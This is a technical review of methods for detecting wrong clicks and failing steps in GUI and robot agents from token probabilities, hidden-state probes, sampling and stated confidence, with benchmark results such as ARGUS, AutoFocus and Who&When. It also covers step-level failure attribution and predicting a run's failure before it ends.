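All these tests score the agent's own click, so their results apply directly to monitoring a live agent. For recorded responses, they show only whether a model spreads its probability more widely when it is about to miss, not how well the score of a recorded click identifies weak steps. Repeating the tests with recorded clicks wouldn't settle that, because the target box would determine both the score and the label. When an agent's most likely click misses the box, the agent usually gives the box a low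 probability, so low scores would coincide with misses almost automatically.

### The ARGUS benchmark

The broadest test is ARGUS, a benchmark by Kumar and colleagues. It covers two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and two specialist GUI agents, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B. Each model attempted tasks from ScreenSpot-v2, ScreenSpot-Pro, and two desktop datasets, OSWorld-G and UI-Vision. For each task, the model produced one greedy click, which the benchmark checked for correctness, plus five randomly sampled clicks, three for reworded instructions, and three for slightly altered screenshots. Kumar and colleagues computed 27 scores from these outputs and the models' internal values. When a score needed fitting, they fitted it on 20% of the tasks and evaluated it on the other 80%, averaging the results over 50 random splits.

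Four groups of scores matter most here:

- **Token probability** covers five scores of the greedy response, including the summed log-probability, perplexity and mean entropy. None of them singles out the coordinate digits.
- **Hidden-state** scores use the vectors that the model computes internally while it writes. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns from labelled clicks to predict from such a vector whether a click is wrong. Other scores in this group measure how far the vector lies from those of correct clicks.
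- **Sampling** scores measure how much the five sampled clicks disagree. Several of them count clicks within 50 pixels of each other as the same.
- **Stated confidence** comes from asking the model how sure it is, or from the probability of the word "True" when it judges its own answer.

The table gives the AUROC of the best score in each group. Picking the best after seeing the results flatters every group a little.

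| Agent and dataset | Click accuracy | Token probability | Hidden states | Sampling | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ScreenSpot-v2 | 88.3% | 0.741 | 0.817 | 0.723 | 0.668 |
| Qwen-7B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 27.4% | 0.873 | 0.883 | 0.817 | 0.682 |
| Qwen-7B, OSWorld-G | 34.1% | 0.758 | 0.786 | 0.769 | 0.719 |
| Qwen-7B, UI-Vision | 15.2% | 0.816 | 0.815 | 0.783 | 0.704 |
| Qwen-72B, ScreenSpot-v2 | 92.7% | 0.664 | 0.764 | 0.733 | 0.633 |
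| Qwen-72B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 44.7% | 0.804 | 0.889 | 0.505 | 0.654 |
| Qwen-72B, OSWorld-G | 53.5% | 0.751 | 0.838 | 0.776 | 0.674 |
| Qwen-72B, UI-Vision | 28.2% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.753 | 0.671 |
| UI-TARS, ScreenSpot-v2 | 87.8% | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.808 | 0.601 |
| UI-TARS, ScreenSpot-Pro | 40.7% | 0.780 | 0.877 | 0.814 | 0.582 |
| UI-TARS, OSWorld-G | 51.3% | 0.718 | 0.863 | 0.773 | 0.635 |
| UI-TARS, UI-Vision | 21.4% | 0.770 | 0.818 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
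| POINTS, ScreenSpot-v2 | 95.5% | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.676 | 0.535 |
| POINTS, ScreenSpot-Pro | 58.3% | 0.780 | 0.881 | 0.637 | 0.620 |
| POINTS, OSWorld-G | 65.9% | 0.725 | 0.820 | 0.614 | 0.580 |
| POINTS, UI-Vision | 53.1% | 0.694 | 0.796 | 0.673 | 0.517 |

Low probability is a sign of a wrong click, but not a reliable one. Token probability scores 0.75 on average, which means that a random wrong click gets a higher probability than a random correct one about one time in four. For three of the four agents, token probability did worst on ScreenSpot-v2, the easiest dataset. This may be because an agent that rarely fails is confident in most of the errors it still makes.

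Hidden states did better than token probability in 15 of the 16 rows, with an average AUROC of 0.83. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a probe learns from labelled clicks by the same agent on the same dataset, while token probability needs no labels. But a probe does not need many labels. For Qwen-72B on ScreenSpot-Pro, it did as well with a tenth of the tasks as with a fifth. Not every hidden-state score works well, and the simplest distance score had an AUROC below 0.5 in 12 of the 16 rows.

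Sampling beat token probability on every dataset for UI-TARS and on none for POINTS. The 0.505 for Qwen-72B on ScreenSpot-Pro looks more like a fault in the saved samples than a weakness of sampling. All six sampling scores there were within 0.01 of 0.5, although they work in different ways and the model's best sampling score on the other datasets was between 0.73 and 0.78.

Token probability performed better than stated confidence in every row. *HyperClick*, a method from *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trains a model to state a confidence with each click because the baseline models were severely overconfident.

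The choice of token score also matters. In *SafeGround*, the spread of ten sampled clicks beat the average token probability by 0.02 to 0.05 for all four agents that allowed the comparison. But when Li and colleagues tested PACE on three other agents, even the unweighted entropy of the coordinate digits beat the *SafeGround* scores. ARGUS used token scores from the whole response, so its results probably understate how well coordinate probabilities can identify wrong clicks.

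### Specialist agents and model size

Kumar and colleagues advise against using token probability as the primary signal for specialist GUI agents, except on ScreenSpot-v2. Averaged over the five token scores, the two specialists' AUROC was lower than that of the two general models by 0.031 on ScreenSpot-Pro, 0.005 on OSWorld-G and 0.043 on UI-Vision, but higher by 0.020 on ScreenSpot-v2.

The specialists also differ from the general models in size, and POINTS has a different base model. To separate these effects, Kumar and colleagues compared individual pairs of models on ScreenSpot-Pro. The table shows the change in average AUROC.

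| Change of model | Token probability | Hidden states | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B to Qwen-72B (size) | −0.095 | −0.012 | −0.277 |
| Qwen-7B to UI-TARS (GUI training, same base) | −0.079 | −0.011 | −0.039 |
| Qwen-7B to POINTS (GUI training, other base) | −0.077 | +0.006 | −0.205 |
| Qwen-72B to POINTS (all three) | +0.018 | +0.018 | +0.072 |

Token probability lost slightly more from the increase in size than from GUI training, so specialization is not the only cause. The first row does not perfectly isolate the effect of size, because the 72B model ran with its weights compressed to 4 bits. The sampling figure in that row also depends on the suspicious 0.505.

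The advice is still sensible, but for a simpler reason. On the three harder datasets, the best hidden-state score beat the best token score by 0.05 to 0.15 for both specialists. This also holds for the general 72B model, where the gap was 0.05 to 0.09. The exception for ScreenSpot-v2 is doubtful because POINTS had a gap of 0.14 there.

If hidden states or labels are unavailable, one can combine token probability with sampling. The CoCoA score does this by multiplying the greedy response's summed log-probability by the share of sampled clicks that land near the greedy click. For UI-TARS, the better of two versions reached 0.799 to 0.842, higher than either factor alone on every dataset. For POINTS, it added almost nothing except on ScreenSpot-v2.

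### What carries over to another dataset or model

ARGUS also tests whether a score that works well in one setting also works well in another. Kumar and colleagues ranked the methods by AUROC for each combination of model and dataset, then compared the rankings using *Spearman's ρ*, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed ones.

| What changes | Mean ρ | Pairs compared |
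|---|---|---|
| Dataset, same open model | 0.79 | 24 |
| Open model, same dataset | 0.69 | 24 |
| Qwen-72B to a closed model, same dataset | 0.08 | 12 |

The ranking of methods is fairly stable when only the dataset changes. Some of this stability is uninformative, because poor methods do poorly on every dataset and a few of the 27 methods are near-duplicates, such as perplexity and its exponential. The best method can still change with the dataset. For POINTS, one probe did best on ScreenSpot-v2, another on ScreenSpot-Pro and UI-Vision, and a distance score on OSWorld-G.

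The closed models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. Their APIs did not return token probabilities or hidden states, so only the eight methods that rely solely on the models' answers could be tested. On average, the rankings of these methods on the closed models barely correlated with their rankings on Qwen-72B, though ρ ranged from −0.76 to 0.88. The smaller number of methods doesn't explain the drop, since the same eight gave a mean ρ of 0.62 between open models.

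Stated confidence was much more useful for some closed models. It did best in 6 of the 12 combinations, and agreement between sampled clicks and the main click did best in the other 6. Gemini's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.966 on ScreenSpot-v2, the highest in the benchmark. Its answers fell into a high-confidence group that was right 95% of the time and a zero-confidence group that was right 2% of the time.

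Kumar and colleagues consider this a genuine signal, but Gemini hit only 44.7% of the targets on a dataset where Qwen-7B hit 88.3%, so many of Gemini's failures may have had an unusual cause. For instance, it mixed two coordinate scales in about 10% of its clicks, and the benchmark's software rejected those clicks. A confidence score that detects such failures may be worse at detecting ordinary misses.

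Even if methods rank in the same order on two datasets, their scores may not be comparable across them, so a threshold that suits one dataset can be wrong for the other.

### Detecting an error, grading it and stating its risk

A click that misses a button by a few pixels may do nothing, while one on the other side of the screen may delete a file. To grade misses, ARGUS divides the distance from the click to the centre of the target by the target's size:

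d = distance / √(width × height)

For a button of 40 by 40 pixels, a click 30 pixels to the right of the centre has d = 0.75, and a click 600 pixels away has d = 15. Kumar and colleagues then tested, on the wrong clicks alone, whether each score ranks the largest misses first.

The best method for detecting errors was also the best for grading them in only 2 of the 16 open-model combinations. In 11 of the 16, the best grading method compared several clicks with one another. This makes sense because the spread of sampled clicks is a distance on the screen, whereas a probe trained on right and wrong answers isn't trained to predict how far a click will miss. No plain token-probability score was the best at grading in any combination.

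Calibration is another separate requirement. The calibration errors above 0.40 mentioned earlier for hidden-state scores matter less than they seem to, because they never occurred for the hidden-state method that ranked clicks best in that combination. But even a good ranking may not support a useful guarantee about where the target is. One can measure how far an agent's clicks land from target centres on a labelled set and take the 90th percentile as a radius. A circle of that radius around a new click should contain the target's centre about 90% of the time. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the radius was between 833 and 1,547 pixels, far too large to show which button the agent should have pressed.

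*SafeGround* uses an uncertainty score to decide which clicks the agent executes, with a statistical guarantee on the share of those clicks that are wrong. The user sets the highest acceptable share, and the method looks for the loosest threshold that meets this limit on a labelled set, with a margin for chance. For example, if a threshold accepts 100 labelled clicks and 5 are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 10.2% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). The threshold therefore meets a limit of 12% but not one of 10%.

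On ScreenSpot-Pro, the method could guarantee only high limits on the error rate. The lowest was 34% for the agent Holo1.5-7B, and no tested limit below 46% was attainable for GTA1-7B. The rule was still useful for deciding when to call a stronger model. Holo1.5-7B alone hit 52.4% of the targets and Gemini 3 Pro alone hit 53.3%, but sending only the uncertain clicks to Gemini raised the accuracy to 58.7%.

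### Using coordinate perplexity to zoom in

On a crowded, high-resolution screen, a model may miss because it cannot see the target clearly. Yao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AutoFocus*, use the probabilities of the coordinate tokens to decide where the model should look again. They first confirmed that wrong clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro had higher coordinate perplexity than correct ones in several models. Their method then works as follows:

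1. The agent writes a click, and the software draws a star at that position on the screenshot.
2. A second model of similar size sees the marked screenshot and judges whether the star is on the target. If so, the click stands.
3. Otherwise the agent samples five clicks, and the software computes the perplexity of the x digits and the y digits separately.
4. The software draws a box around each sampled click, extending further along the axis with the higher perplexity. It keeps up to three of these boxes and adds two larger regions that summarize all five clicks.
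5. The agent sees an enlarged crop of each region and clicks again.
6. The second model compares the new clicks, each marked on the full screenshot, and picks one.

For most models, a box extends 150 pixels times the perplexity in each direction. With a perplexity of 2.0 for x and 1.2 for y, it is 600 pixels wide and 360 high. The software then lengthens the shorter side halfway towards the longer one, which makes the crop 600 by 480. If the model is certain of a coordinate, the perplexity is 1, which would give a side of 300 pixels, but the minimum crop is 336 by 336. A perplexity below 1.12 therefore doesn't affect the size of the crop unless the software lengthens that side to bring it closer to the other.

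| Agent | ScreenSpot-Pro, before | ScreenSpot-Pro, with *AutoFocus* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.8% | 65.1% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 35.7% | 45.1% |
| GTA1-7B | 50.1% | 54.8% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 50.3% | 67.8% |

On ScreenSpot-v2, where the agents had less room to improve, the gains were between 1.2 and 4.9 points.

Perplexity accounts for only part of these gains. When Yao and colleagues replaced the separate x and y perplexities with a single value for the whole response, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 35.4% to 34.1%. It fell much further, to 31.6%, when they chose the final click by confidence instead of comparing marked screenshots. The visual check, not probability, also triggers the zoom. *UI-Zoomer* (2026) gives more direct evidence on using probability as the trigger. It combines token confidence with the agreement between sampled clicks to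 decide which predictions need a closer look, and it gained up to 13.4 points on ScreenSpot-Pro.

*AutoFocus* uses two model calls for a click that passes its check and up to 13 for one that fails: the first click, the check, five samples, five crops and the final comparison, which may have to process five full screenshots. The extra computation is manageable if few clicks fail the check, but on ScreenSpot-Pro most of these agents miss about half the targets or more.

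### Running the test on your own agent

The best score varies with the agent, so a small test is worth running before relying on one. We start with a few hundred steps from tasks the agent did not train on. The agent writes its own response at each step, and we save the token numbers and their distributions. Someone should look at the clicks that miss the target box, because some will be valid alternatives. The exact edge of the box matters less. When Kumar and colleagues enlarged every box by 5 or 10 pixels on each side, the best method stayed the same in all 16 combinations.

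Next we divide the sample into a calibration part and a test part. All steps of a task must go into the same part, or a probe could do well by recognizing the task rather than the wrong clicks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), which concerns the failure of whole tasks, follows this rule. We fit probes, thresholds and calibration curves using only the calibration part. We also choose between scores using only that part, because the best of ten scores on a small sample leads partly by luck.

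The number of errors limits the precision more than the number of steps does. For a true AUROC of 0.75, a standard approximation gives these 95% margins:

| Wrong clicks | Correct clicks | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 380 | ±0.13 |
| 100 | 300 | ±0.06 |

A *bootstrap* gives an interval without a formula. It repeatedly draws a new sample from the test tasks, allowing the same task to appear more than once, and recomputes the result each time:

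```
repeat 2,000 times:
    draw as many tasks as the test part contains, with replacement
    a = AUROC of the score on all steps of these tasks
    b = AUROC of the baseline on the same steps
    save a and a - b
report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a and of a - b
```

Computing both AUROCs on the same draw makes the comparison more precise, because a draw with unusually hard tasks affects both. Li and colleagues made this paired comparison between PACE and equal weights, using single clicks as the units.

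Redrawing the tasks is essential. ARGUS computes the intervals for its best methods by redrawing the 50 random splits, which all contain the same clicks. For POINTS on ScreenSpot-v2, the published interval is 0.839 to 0.848. But POINTS makes only about 57 errors there (95.5% accuracy on 1,272 tasks), so the approximation above gives a margin of roughly ±0.07. The large gaps between hidden states and token probability probably remain after this correction, but differences of 0.01 between methods do not mean much.

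Finally, the score has to beat a baseline that uses only the action type. Suppose a test of 1,000 steps contains 630 clicks, of which 40% are wrong, and 370 other actions, of which 10% are wrong. A baseline that gives every click a high risk and every other action a low one has an AUROC of 0.67. A summed log-probability can reflect the same difference between action types, because clicks contain coordinate digits, which are often uncertain, while a "go back" action has none.

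Results that combine several action types therefore need care. *GUI-JEPA* (2026) describes a mobile agent that chooses between candidate actions. The gap between its two best candidates' scores flags wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.74. Clicks make up 63% of the steps, so part of that figure could reflect the action type alone. Computing the AUROC separately for each action type removes this effect. If a score reached 0.74 over all steps but only 0.60 among clicks, the higher figure would mostly reflect that clicking is harder than going back.

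## Finding the failing step in a whole trajectory

In the single-click tests, every click had its own target box, so each error was visible where it happened. In a whole task, one wrong press changes all the later screens, and the run can look normal until the end. There are two ways to find the failing step. The first replays a successful recording under teacher forcing and scores the recorded actions to see where the agent would depart from them. The second scores the agent's own responses in a run that has already failed.

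### Replaying a recording

Suppose a second agent attempts the alarm task. At each recorded step, we add up the probabilities of all acceptable actions, meaning those that lead to the next recorded screen. The agent leaves the path for the first time at step t if it acts acceptably at every earlier step and then does something else. If qₖ is the probability of an acceptable action at step k, then

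P(first departure at t) = q₁ · q₂ · … · qₜ₋₁ · (1 − qₜ)

The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | Acceptable action | Still on the path before this step | First departure at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The agent has a 0.49 probability of completing the path. Almost three quarters of its departures from the path happen at step 3, where it has to type the time.

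Here the weakest step is also the most likely first departure, but the two can differ. Suppose another agent has a probability of 0.50 at step 2, 0.40 at step 4 and 1 everywhere else. It first departs at step 2 with probability 0.50 and at step 4 with probability 0.30, because half of its runs never reach step 4. Someone watching rollouts would mostly see failures at step 2. Yet perfecting step 4 would raise the probability of completing the path from 0.20 to 0.50, compared with 0.40 for perfecting step 2. Replay can therefore reveal weak late steps that rollouts rarely reach.

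Each qₖ is conditional on the agent having stayed on the path so far, so the formula doesn't require the steps to be independent. Like any offline evaluation, it requires that the recorded history and screens can stand in for the agent's own, and that the recording is correct.

The agent must also sample its actions according to their probabilities. An agent that always takes the most likely action behaves the same way in every run. It never departs at step 3 if a single action has the whole 0.60, but it always departs there if two acceptable actions have 0.30 each and one wrong action has the remaining 0.40.

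Finally, an agent can leave the path and still succeed. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran eleven models on 169 tasks in ten Android apps, for a total of 3,718 runs. Among the successful runs, 37% of those with detailed instructions and 46% of those with only a short goal strayed from the valid routes at some point. The 0.49 is therefore the probability of following one path, and the agent's success rate could be considerably higher.

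### Where the recording stops applying

If the recorded actions are to press "Weekdays" and then "Save", but the agent presses "Every day" first, it may well still give "Save" a high probability on its own screen, where that action would save the wrong alarm. Once the agent has departed from the recorded trajectory, a high probability for a recorded action no longer means that the agent is doing well.

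To find this point, we compare the rollout with the recording step by step from the start, checking whether the two screens serve the same purpose and whether the two actions have the same effect. At the first step where the actions differ, the context is still shared, so we can score both responses in it. In the alarm task, the agent's press of "Every day" scores −0.11 and the recorded press of "Weekdays" scores −3.22, so the agent clearly preferred the error. Scores of −0.7 and −0.8 would mean it nearly chose correctly.

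We can match screens the way *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does. It treats two screens as the same state if they allow the same task-relevant action towards the same goal, however different they look. An agent may also take extra steps, such as waiting for a page to load, closing a pop-up, or tapping a text field before typing where the recording has a single "type" action. We can skip or merge such steps and continue.

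GraceBench, the benchmark from *How GUI Agents Fail*, replaces the single recording with a map of each app. The ten maps contain 2,909 screens and the transitions between them, including alternative routes to a goal. An AI evaluator watches a video of each step, finds the screens before and after the action on the map, and gives the step one of four labels:

- **On path**: the action follows a valid transition for the task.
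- **Stagnation**: nothing meaningful changes.
- **Deviation**: the agent leaves the part of the map that belongs to the task.
- **Recovery**: the agent returns to it.

Human experts checked the labels on a 10% sample. Agents recovered from between 56% and 86% of their deviations, depending on the model and the instructions. Successful recoveries took 1.4 to 2.3 steps on average.

If the agent returns to a recorded screen after a detour, we can again score the recorded response there, with the agent's real history in the context. But the detour may have left a lasting change that the screen doesn't show. For example, the top of the alarm list might look right while there is a wrong alarm further down.

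### Scoring a failed rollout

Without a usable recording, we can score only the agent's own responses. Here is a failed run by the first agent, the one that presses "Every day", with the log-probabilities of its own actions. The log-probabilities after step 4 are invented.

| Step | Own action | Log-probability | Running mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open the Clock app | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2 | click the plus button | −0.22 | −0.14 |
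| 3 | type "06:30" | −0.51 | −0.26 |
| 4 | click "Every day" | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| 5 | click "Save" | −0.15 | −0.21 |
| 6 | reopen the alarm | −1.20 | −0.37 |
| 7 | scroll down | −1.90 | −0.59 |
| 8 | go back | −2.40 | −0.82 |
| 9 | declare the task finished | −0.70 | −0.80 |

The *decisive error step*, the earliest step whose error caused the failure, is step 4, which has the second-highest score in the run. Three rules for locating it from the scores all give later steps. The lowest score is at step 8, the first sharp drop (a fall of more than 1 from the previous step) is at step 6, and the running mean falls below −0.5 at step 7.

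The misreading that led the agent to press "Every day" also led it to give that action a high probability, so the action's own score cannot reveal the error. (The Progress Advantage method takes a different approach and compares two likelihoods of the same action.) The error becomes visible only after step 5, when the list of alarms reads "Every day" and no longer matches the instruction. The agent's probabilities then spread out because it has several plausible ways to continue from a situation that demonstrations rarely contain.

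The first sharp drop in score at least points to the beginning of the trouble, so it's a reasonable place to start reading backwards. The drop should be measured in percentiles within each action type, because raw scores also fall whenever a long typed text follows an easy click. The lowest score often comes later, after the error, and a longer run has more chances to produce a low score. A running mean is steadier but responds slowly. After fifty steps at −0.1, a single step at −3 moves it by only 0.06, so it is better suited to deciding whether to stop a run than to finding an error.

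*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as a decisive error if the run succeeds when that step's action is replaced with a corrective one, everything before it is kept, and the system continues from there. The earliest such step is the root cause. One new run is not enough to identify a decisive error if the agent samples its actions. The agent in the example does something valid at step 4 in about one run in ten, so a rerun from step 3 could succeed by luck even if nothing was wrong there. Repeating each rerun several times guards against this.

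### Likelihood and the decisive error

Who&When is a set of failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Annotators marked the decisive error step in each run and the agent responsible. The set has 126 shorter runs, averaging 9 steps, and 58 longer ones, averaging 52. The agents exchange text, although some of the longer runs include web browsing.

In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the step with the highest perplexity in each of these runs is the decisive one. The highest-perplexity step was decisive in 3.7% of the shorter runs and 8.0% of the longer ones. For the shorter runs, this is worse than guessing at random, which would be right at least 10% of the time because none of them has more than ten steps.

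Qwen3.5-9B, a separate model, computed these perplexities from the finished runs, so they measure how unlikely the text was under that model, not under the agents that wrote it. An agent's own probabilities might work better, but the steps after an error would still be a problem, which Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call *downstream contamination*. In one run, a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page, and the agents made more mistakes in the following steps as they tried to recover.

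Their remedy is to pass some of the suspicion back to earlier steps:

new score of step i = S(i) + γ · B(i)

S(i) is the step's own error score. B(i) is an average of the later steps' scores, weighted by the reading model's attention from each later step to step i. The factor γ is between 0 and 1. With the hidden-state error score described below, this raised accuracy from 39.1% to 47.6% on the shorter runs but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the longer ones.

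In the alarm run, the same correction to the log-probabilities would still leave the symptom, step 8, with a higher error score than the cause, step 4. With the negative log-probability as the error score and γ = 1, step 4 could rise from 0.11 to at most 2.51, while step 8 would rise from 2.40 to 3.10. A two-stage search avoids ranking causes and symptoms by the same score. According to Jin and colleagues, the MASPrism method uses low likelihood only to find symptoms, then follows attention weights back to possible causes.

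### Attribution from hidden states

Hidden states locate decisive errors better than perplexity does. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues average the reading model's hidden states over the tokens of each step. They then compute the main directions in which these averages vary across many failed runs without step labels. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the directions mainly describe ordinary steps. A step gets a high error score if it projects weakly onto a chosen group of these directions. The method uses some labelled runs to choose the group and the other settings.

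Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, instead used labelled steps to train linear probes on the hidden states of seven small open models. They also asked the same models directly which step was decisive. The probes found the decisive step in 37% to 48% of the shorter Who&When runs and 18% to 29% of the longer ones. Prompting found it in at most 24% of the shorter runs and 18% of the longer ones. The hidden states evidently contained information about the error that the models' answers did not reflect.

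Prompting strong models directly worked better than using the probes. GPT-5.6 Terra found the decisive step in 52% of the shorter runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39% of the longer ones. The percentages for the longer runs imply a test set of only 28 runs, so each run changes the result by 3.6 points.

Jin and colleagues report that raw hidden states separate decisive steps poorly from the others. They compared last-layer states by overall similarity, which depends on every direction. The probes could still do better because a probe learns which directions matter and can use other layers. After training an encoder on labelled runs, Jin and colleagues also improved on earlier methods, by 5.7 points on the shorter runs and 9.2 on the longer ones. For a GUI agent, the model reading the run would also have to process screenshots, which none of these Who&When tests included.

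### Predicting failure before the run ends

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor could recognize a failing run halfway through, which would save the remaining steps. The runs came from text-only research agents, which search the web and read pages to answer difficult questions. Five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, attempted each question in three sets eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per run. At every step, the researchers recorded the perplexity, the entropy, the least probable token, the highest token entropy and the model's own stated confidence from 0 to 100.

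Halfway through the runs, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60 for predicting failure, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way. Stated confidence reached 0.85, but only at the end. A trained classifier that combined the five signals did not beat stated confidence alone at any point.

The results for complete runs also show how much the rule for combining steps matters. The table gives the AUROC of perplexity across the 15 combinations of model and question set.

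| Perplexity of | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The worst step | 0.67 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| The last step | 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.85 |
| The last five steps, averaged | 0.62 | 0.45 to 0.81 |
| All steps, averaged | 0.58 | 0.27 to 0.73 |

For DeepSeek-V3.2, the average over all steps scored between 0.27 and 0.39, so runs with higher perplexity succeeded more often. A rule that works for one model can therefore give reversed predictions for another. Using the worst step gave more consistent results, but part of its success may come from run length, because hard questions lead to long runs and long runs contain worse extremes.

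Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals to *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. Its earlier confidence was therefore about the abandoned path. In BrowseComp, one of the question sets, 87% of runs contained a switch, with an average of 8.5 switches per run. Before the last switch, stated confidence barely correlated with the outcome (below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

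Hard questions could cause both the switching and the weak signals, so the researchers repeated the analysis within groups of similar difficulty for one model. On medium questions, the AUROC rose from 0.54 just before the last switch to 0.82 five steps after it, and the other groups showed a similar rise. However, the later step is also closer to the end of the run, where confidence becomes informative anyway. A live monitor also cannot identify the last switch when it happens.

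They then compared two ways of using confidence. In the first, the agent pauses to reflect and replan whenever its stated confidence drops below 0.8. In the second, the agent finishes the run and starts again if its final confidence is below 0.9, after being told that its previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave higher accuracy for both models on all three question sets, with similar numbers of steps. Halfway through a run, flagging confidence below 0.9 caught 96% of the failing runs, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed. Flagging every run would have been almost as precise, since 62% of all runs failed.

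GUI agents may not behave the same way, and *Last Step Matters* lists desktop control among the areas still to examine. Searching the web changes nothing, so an agent can abandon a bad line of search without consequences. In command-line tasks, where actions change files, agents switched paths less often, and the halfway AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.66 and 0.78. GUI tasks mix harmless actions, such as scrolling, with actions that have lasting effects, such as saving an alarm or sending a message. Those effects also make restarts riskier, because a second attempt at the alarm task begins with the wrong alarm already saved unless someone resets the phone first.

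An outside observer may notice failure earlier than the agent does. A second model read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs, looking for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, it predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. Darabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *GroundControl* that a navigation agent can be confident at every step while it goes back and forth or makes no progress. Their score relies on the distance to the goal, which a GUI agent normally doesn't know, but loops are easy to see on a screen. With detailed instructions, 65% of the failed GraceBench runs contained a loop, compared with 21% of the successful ones.

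### Robot policies

Some robot policies resemble GUI agents more closely, because they take camera images and an instruction and output their movements as tokens. In *INSIGHT* (2025), Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald tried to predict when such a policy needs human help. For every action token, they recorded the entropy, the log-probability and two measures based on the raw logits. They then used a small transformer to classify, from the whole sequence of values for a step, whether the robot should ask for help.

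They trained one version on expert labels for every step and another only on whether each run succeeded. For comparison, they set thresholds on each step's entropy or perplexity, chosen to miss at most 20% of the steps where help was needed. The table shows results on 160 runs of familiar tasks, scored against the expert step labels.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, step labels | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
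| Transformer, run outcomes only | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Entropy threshold | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Perplexity threshold | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.44 |

Precision is the share of flagged steps that needed help, recall is the share of steps needing help that the method flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The thresholds had to catch most steps needing help, which partly explains their low precision. Still, the transformer trained on step labels had almost the same recall with far fewer false alarms, so the sequence of token values contains more information than a single summary of it.

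The experts labelled a step as needing help if its action did not contribute to the task. This includes unproductive actions after an error, so the method detects that a robot is in trouble but not necessarily which step caused it. In a separate real-time test, the version with step labels flagged 47% of the steps in failed runs and 5% in successful ones.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) predicts the outcome of a robot's run from the probabilities the robot has given its actions so far. On new tasks, averages and maxima of these probabilities or their entropies had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.63. A small network trained on the same kind of input reached 0.57 to 0.83.

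The network outputs a probability of success f(t) after each step t. Ordinary training would compare every f(t) with the final outcome, y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Temporal-difference training compares each prediction with the one after it, and only the last prediction, at step T, with the outcome:

loss = Σₜ (f(t) − f(t + 1))² + (f(T) − y)²

The sum runs over all steps before the last. In each update, f(t + 1) is a fixed target, so information about the outcome moves backwards through the run. Most of the improvement over the raw probabilities came from training on outcomes. The network reached 0.53 to 0.83 with ordinary training, and the temporal-difference loss added 0.004 to 0.16.

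Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also explain why raw probabilities do so badly. If human demonstrators opened and closed the robot's gripper at random while it was empty, the policy learns to be uncertain about an action that makes no difference. A GUI agent can likewise be uncertain how far to scroll when any distance would work. The network learns to ignore such steps because it is trained on outcomes.

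Looking for the step at which f, the predicted probability of success, falls the most might work better than looking for the first sharp drop, but this is untested. A network given only action probabilities would probably still miss a confident error until its consequences appear. The network may also need retraining for each setting. When the researchers moved one from simulation to a real robot arm, its AUROC was 0.54.

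### GUI trajectories with step labels

CUAStepBench, introduced in *SeekJudge* (2026), provides the necessary labels for GUI agents. It contains 278 tasks in 177 applications, and humans judged whether each run succeeded and whether each of the roughly 5,000 steps in the benchmark was correct. About 500 steps were errors, so a judge that approves every step is right 90% of the time but finds no errors. The *CUAStepBench Leaderboard* therefore reports the F1 for error steps. A version of SeekJudge that combines DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash found 43.0% of the error steps, and 48.7% of the steps it flagged were errors, for an F1 of 45.7%. Flagging 500 steps at random would give an F1 of about 10%.

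*CUARewardBench* (2025) also has a correctness label for each step, along with the screenshot and the agent's reasoning and action. The labels in both sets mark whether a step was wrong, not whether it was decisive. An agent may recover from its first wrong step and fail later for another reason, so the first wrong step in a failed run is a reasonable but uncertain guess for the decisive one.

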